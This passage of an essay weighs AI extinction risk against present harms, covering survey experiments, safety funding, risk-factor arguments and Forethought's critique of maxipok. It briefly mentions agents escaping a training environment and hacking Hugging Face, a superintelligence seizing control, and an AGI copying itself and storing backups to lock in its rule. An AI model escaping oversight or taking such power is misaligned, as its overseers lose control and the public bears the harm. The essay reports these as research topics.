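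Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with their opening lines. Each set of five was about existential risk, present problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings, compared with no headlines.

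| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, only +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 were statistically significant. All three are increases, the last in concern about present harms.

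The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). In the larger June study, the same rating rose slightly, and the margin of error makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A fall of that size would be small on a ten-point scale. In every group, people also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

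In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. That is a fair summary for individuals, but participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger a 10, but a legislature with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them.

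*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but not as an answer to which problems institutions, funders and regulators take up. Noema suggested in 2023 that institutions could be distracted because their attention is limited and people take cues from each other about where to direct it. An experiment in which people answer alone can't detect this.

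### Headlines and laws since then

Hoes and Gilardi finished their surveys two years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. By the end of September 2026, the L.A. Times columnist wrote that nearly every news site and cable show had taken up the extinction story and that politicians were rushing to propose laws. This was an impression, and the columnist gave no count to support it. A better test would compare the number of stories about bias, fraud and job losses before and after the resignation.

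According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The committee also said catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

California has since passed laws on both. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. So a legislature can deal with both problems in one session, though California's has far more time for technology than most. It is still unclear whether extinction warnings have displaced other laws elsewhere.

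### Who gets the money and the people?

Funding for extinction work has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for AI safety in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026, with $352 million committed in August. The 11 funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are best guesses that count some money twice and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

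The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. *Safety Research & Resources* estimates that about 400 people worked full time on research in the field in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. It also mentions a wider estimate of several thousand that includes company and university staff.

Philanthropic money for present harms is much harder to add up, but it appears to be far smaller. In October 2025, ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, to make AI serve people better. Coefficient Giving is offering $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is at most 3% of what it expects to spend on AI safety this year.

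Philanthropy is a poor measure of effort on present harms, though, because public bodies also deal with them. Police investigate fraud, data protection authorities fine companies, and courts hear claims from people who have lost benefits or jobs. Most of these officials wouldn't describe themselves as working on AI, so a count of AI ethics researchers wouldn't include them. There is no comparable public service for preventing extinction.

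Greaves and MacAskill's claim that extinction risk is neglected needs updating. Coefficient Giving now spends more than 30 times what the field's one major foundation spent on AI safety and policy in 2020. If the good done by another dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, another dollar now does about a thirtieth of the good it did in 2020. For someone who counts only living people and thinks that work on present harms saves lives as cheaply as bednets, the probability of extinction at which both kinds of work do equal good per dollar would rise from 0.3% to about 10%.

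That is probably too pessimistic. Greaves and MacAskill's guess covered the effect of a whole billion dollars, so it already allowed for some diminishing returns, and researchers now have far more capable models to study. But anyone who still uses the guess should explain why so much new money hasn't changed it.

Money may no longer be the main shortage either. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. One of its employees writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation closed an open call for proposals because it didn't have enough people to run the call and also seek out new projects. Together, the funders in the bulletin have about 110 grantmaking staff, or one for every $16 million they expect to give in 2026. Neglect is therefore a better reason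 to change careers than to donate.

Coefficient Giving's other main causes include global health and farm animals, so a dollar it moves into AI safety would probably have gone to those causes otherwise, not to campaigns against biased algorithms. The evidence so far suggests that funding is growing even there. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces that Coefficient Giving has committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which finds highly cost-effective health programmes. However, a donor that gave nothing to AI safety could have given GiveWell even more.

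The two kinds of work compete more directly for people. A graduate who knows machine learning could study bias in hospital software or the goals of advanced models, but can't do both full time.

### Can present harms make extinction more likely?

If present harms raise the risk of extinction, reducing them also reduces that risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that they could raise it, without assuming AGI. They take the term "existential risk factor" from Ord, and it means something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes us less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push the countries involved to build or use weapons that would.

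They trace several routes of this kind:

- **Information:** Recommendation systems favour posts that make people angry, which deepens political divisions and spreads false stories. A public that distrusts its government is less likely to accept vaccines or quarantine in a pandemic.
- **Conflict:** Countries that race to lead in AI may cut corners on safety and cooperate less on everything else. AI-assisted cyberattacks could also make a nuclear power fear for its weapons and strike first.
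- **Surveillance:** Facial recognition and similar tools make it easier for a repressive government to stay in power. A regime that lasted forever would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Each route is plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any of them adds to the risk, and they deliberately leave out the ways AI could lower it. Suppose AI-driven distrust made an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic a tenth more likely. On Ord's figures, the risk over a century would rise from 3% to 3.3%, and the risk over 20 years by about 0.06 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would mean about 5 million expected deaths. This is seven times the high estimate for all of AI's present harms over 20 years if they don't grow, but the comparison depends entirely on the one-tenth increase, which is made up for illustration.

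Even a rough version of this reasoning changes which present harms matter most. False stories about vaccines would rank higher, while voice-cloning fraud would probably rank lower because it ruins individuals but does little to weaken a country's ability to handle a pandemic.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. On this "accumulative" view, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The usual "decisive" view is that catastrophe comes as a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over.

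Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which no single AI system could have ended civilisation. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and order can't be restored because nobody trusts official instructions. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

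One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 spread disruption everywhere within months. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but the world also recovered from it. Parfit thought the survivors of a war that killed 99% of humanity could rebuild, so Kasirzadeh needs to explain why survivors couldn't do so in 2040, and why people wouldn't repair the damage along the way. The Dutch benefits affair, for example, badly damaged trust in the state, but the cabinet resigned over it in 2021 and the government began paying compensation.

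Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh responds by proposing separate bodies that monitor each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system. Guarding against the decisive route, by contrast, calls for central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give the two routes equal attention. The argument so far shows that the accumulative route is possible, which justifies some research on it but not an equal share.

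### Work that serves both

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the *Nature* editorial by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Some measures help with both. Evaluators who test a model before its release can check whether it encourages suicidal users to harm themselves and whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Both checks require the same access to the model and the same legal power to delay its release. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would cover a chatbot linked to a death as well as agents that escape from a training environment, like those that hacked Hugging Face.

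Liability also helps with both, but more with present harms. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and courts can make it pay for a wrongly denied loan or a faulty medical device. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Even for a disaster that killed a million people, the damages would be far more than most companies could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less than it should.

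An article in Noema that is skeptical that superintelligence will kill us argues that work on present concerns can also help prevent existential risks. One of its examples is AI built into a nuclear weapons system. A flawed and fairly stupid AI could start a war by accident, so keeping AI out of launch decisions makes sense whatever one thinks about AGI.

Some work addresses only one of the two problems. Correcting hospital software that underestimates how much care Black patients need makes care fairer today but does almost nothing to prevent extinction. Building a refuge from which survivors could rebuild civilisation would not help those patients. Other measures help with one problem but make the other worse. Publishing a model's full code and parameters lets outside researchers look for bias in it, but also lets anyone remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with weapons.

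A donor or a government should therefore fund the shared measures before arguing about the rest. That won't end the disagreement, because someone still has to decide how to divide the testers' time between pathogens and bias.

### Losses that might be permanent

Comparing extinction with present harms also leaves out a third possibility, that a present problem never ends. Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, so it gives such a problem top priority only if the problem is bad enough to count as one. Forethought gives an example of what this can miss, in which terrorists with engineered pathogens pose a 1% risk of extinction this century and a strong world government would remove that risk. But the government would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts.

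The gain from any action can be split into two parts:

**Gain** = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. If a good future is worth 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 through greater safety and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 through a worse future, for a net loss of 4. We would still choose the world government under maxipok, because that rule depends only on P.

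Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, since then only the chance of catastrophe would be worth changing. Forethought considers several reasons to expect this. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is good and pursue it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, so a hundred billion happy, free people would already be close to it. But there doesn't seem to be a similar limit to how bad suffering can make a future. If a vast future of suffering is even slightly likely, it could then outweigh every good future, and survival would do more harm than good in expectation.

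Another reason is that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than almost any other, which would make all ordinary futures seem worthless by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this, but replies that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. The value of the future would then depend on the share of space controlled by groups that use it well, which could be anything from none to all.

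Defenders of maxipok can also say that the effects of everything except extinction fade, since empires and constitutions don't last for millions of years. Forethought answers that AGI could change this, because a system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check that its goals hadn't drifted. Forethought thinks that some arrangement of power or values is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. There is little evidence for this judgement. It also relies on AGI, so someone who doubts that AGI is coming has little reason to think that today's injustices will last forever.

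People who do expect AGI have reason to sort present problems by how likely they are to become permanent. The state can compensate a family it has wronged, and a new government can scrap a biased scoring system, but whoever holds concentrated power can use it to stay in power. Forethought gives the example of a dictator who is secure for only ten years, uses them to gain another twenty, and still holds power when AGI arrives.

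For someone who counts future people, permanent rule by one small group could be comparable to extinction. Suppose that such rule would destroy a tenth of the future's value, and that limits on the power of AI companies and governments lowered its chance by one percentage point. Those limits would be worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which is 100 times the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion of AI spending achieves. These inputs are guesses, but they are no less grounded than the guesses about extinction. Someone who counts only living people would also want to avoid such a regime, but the prospect of it lasting a million years would add little to their reasons.

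The two aims may also compete most directly here. Licensing only two companies to train the most capable models would make dangerous experiments easier to prevent, and might well lower the risk of extinction. But it would also give those companies, and whichever government controls them, the kind of power that Forethought wants to keep divided.
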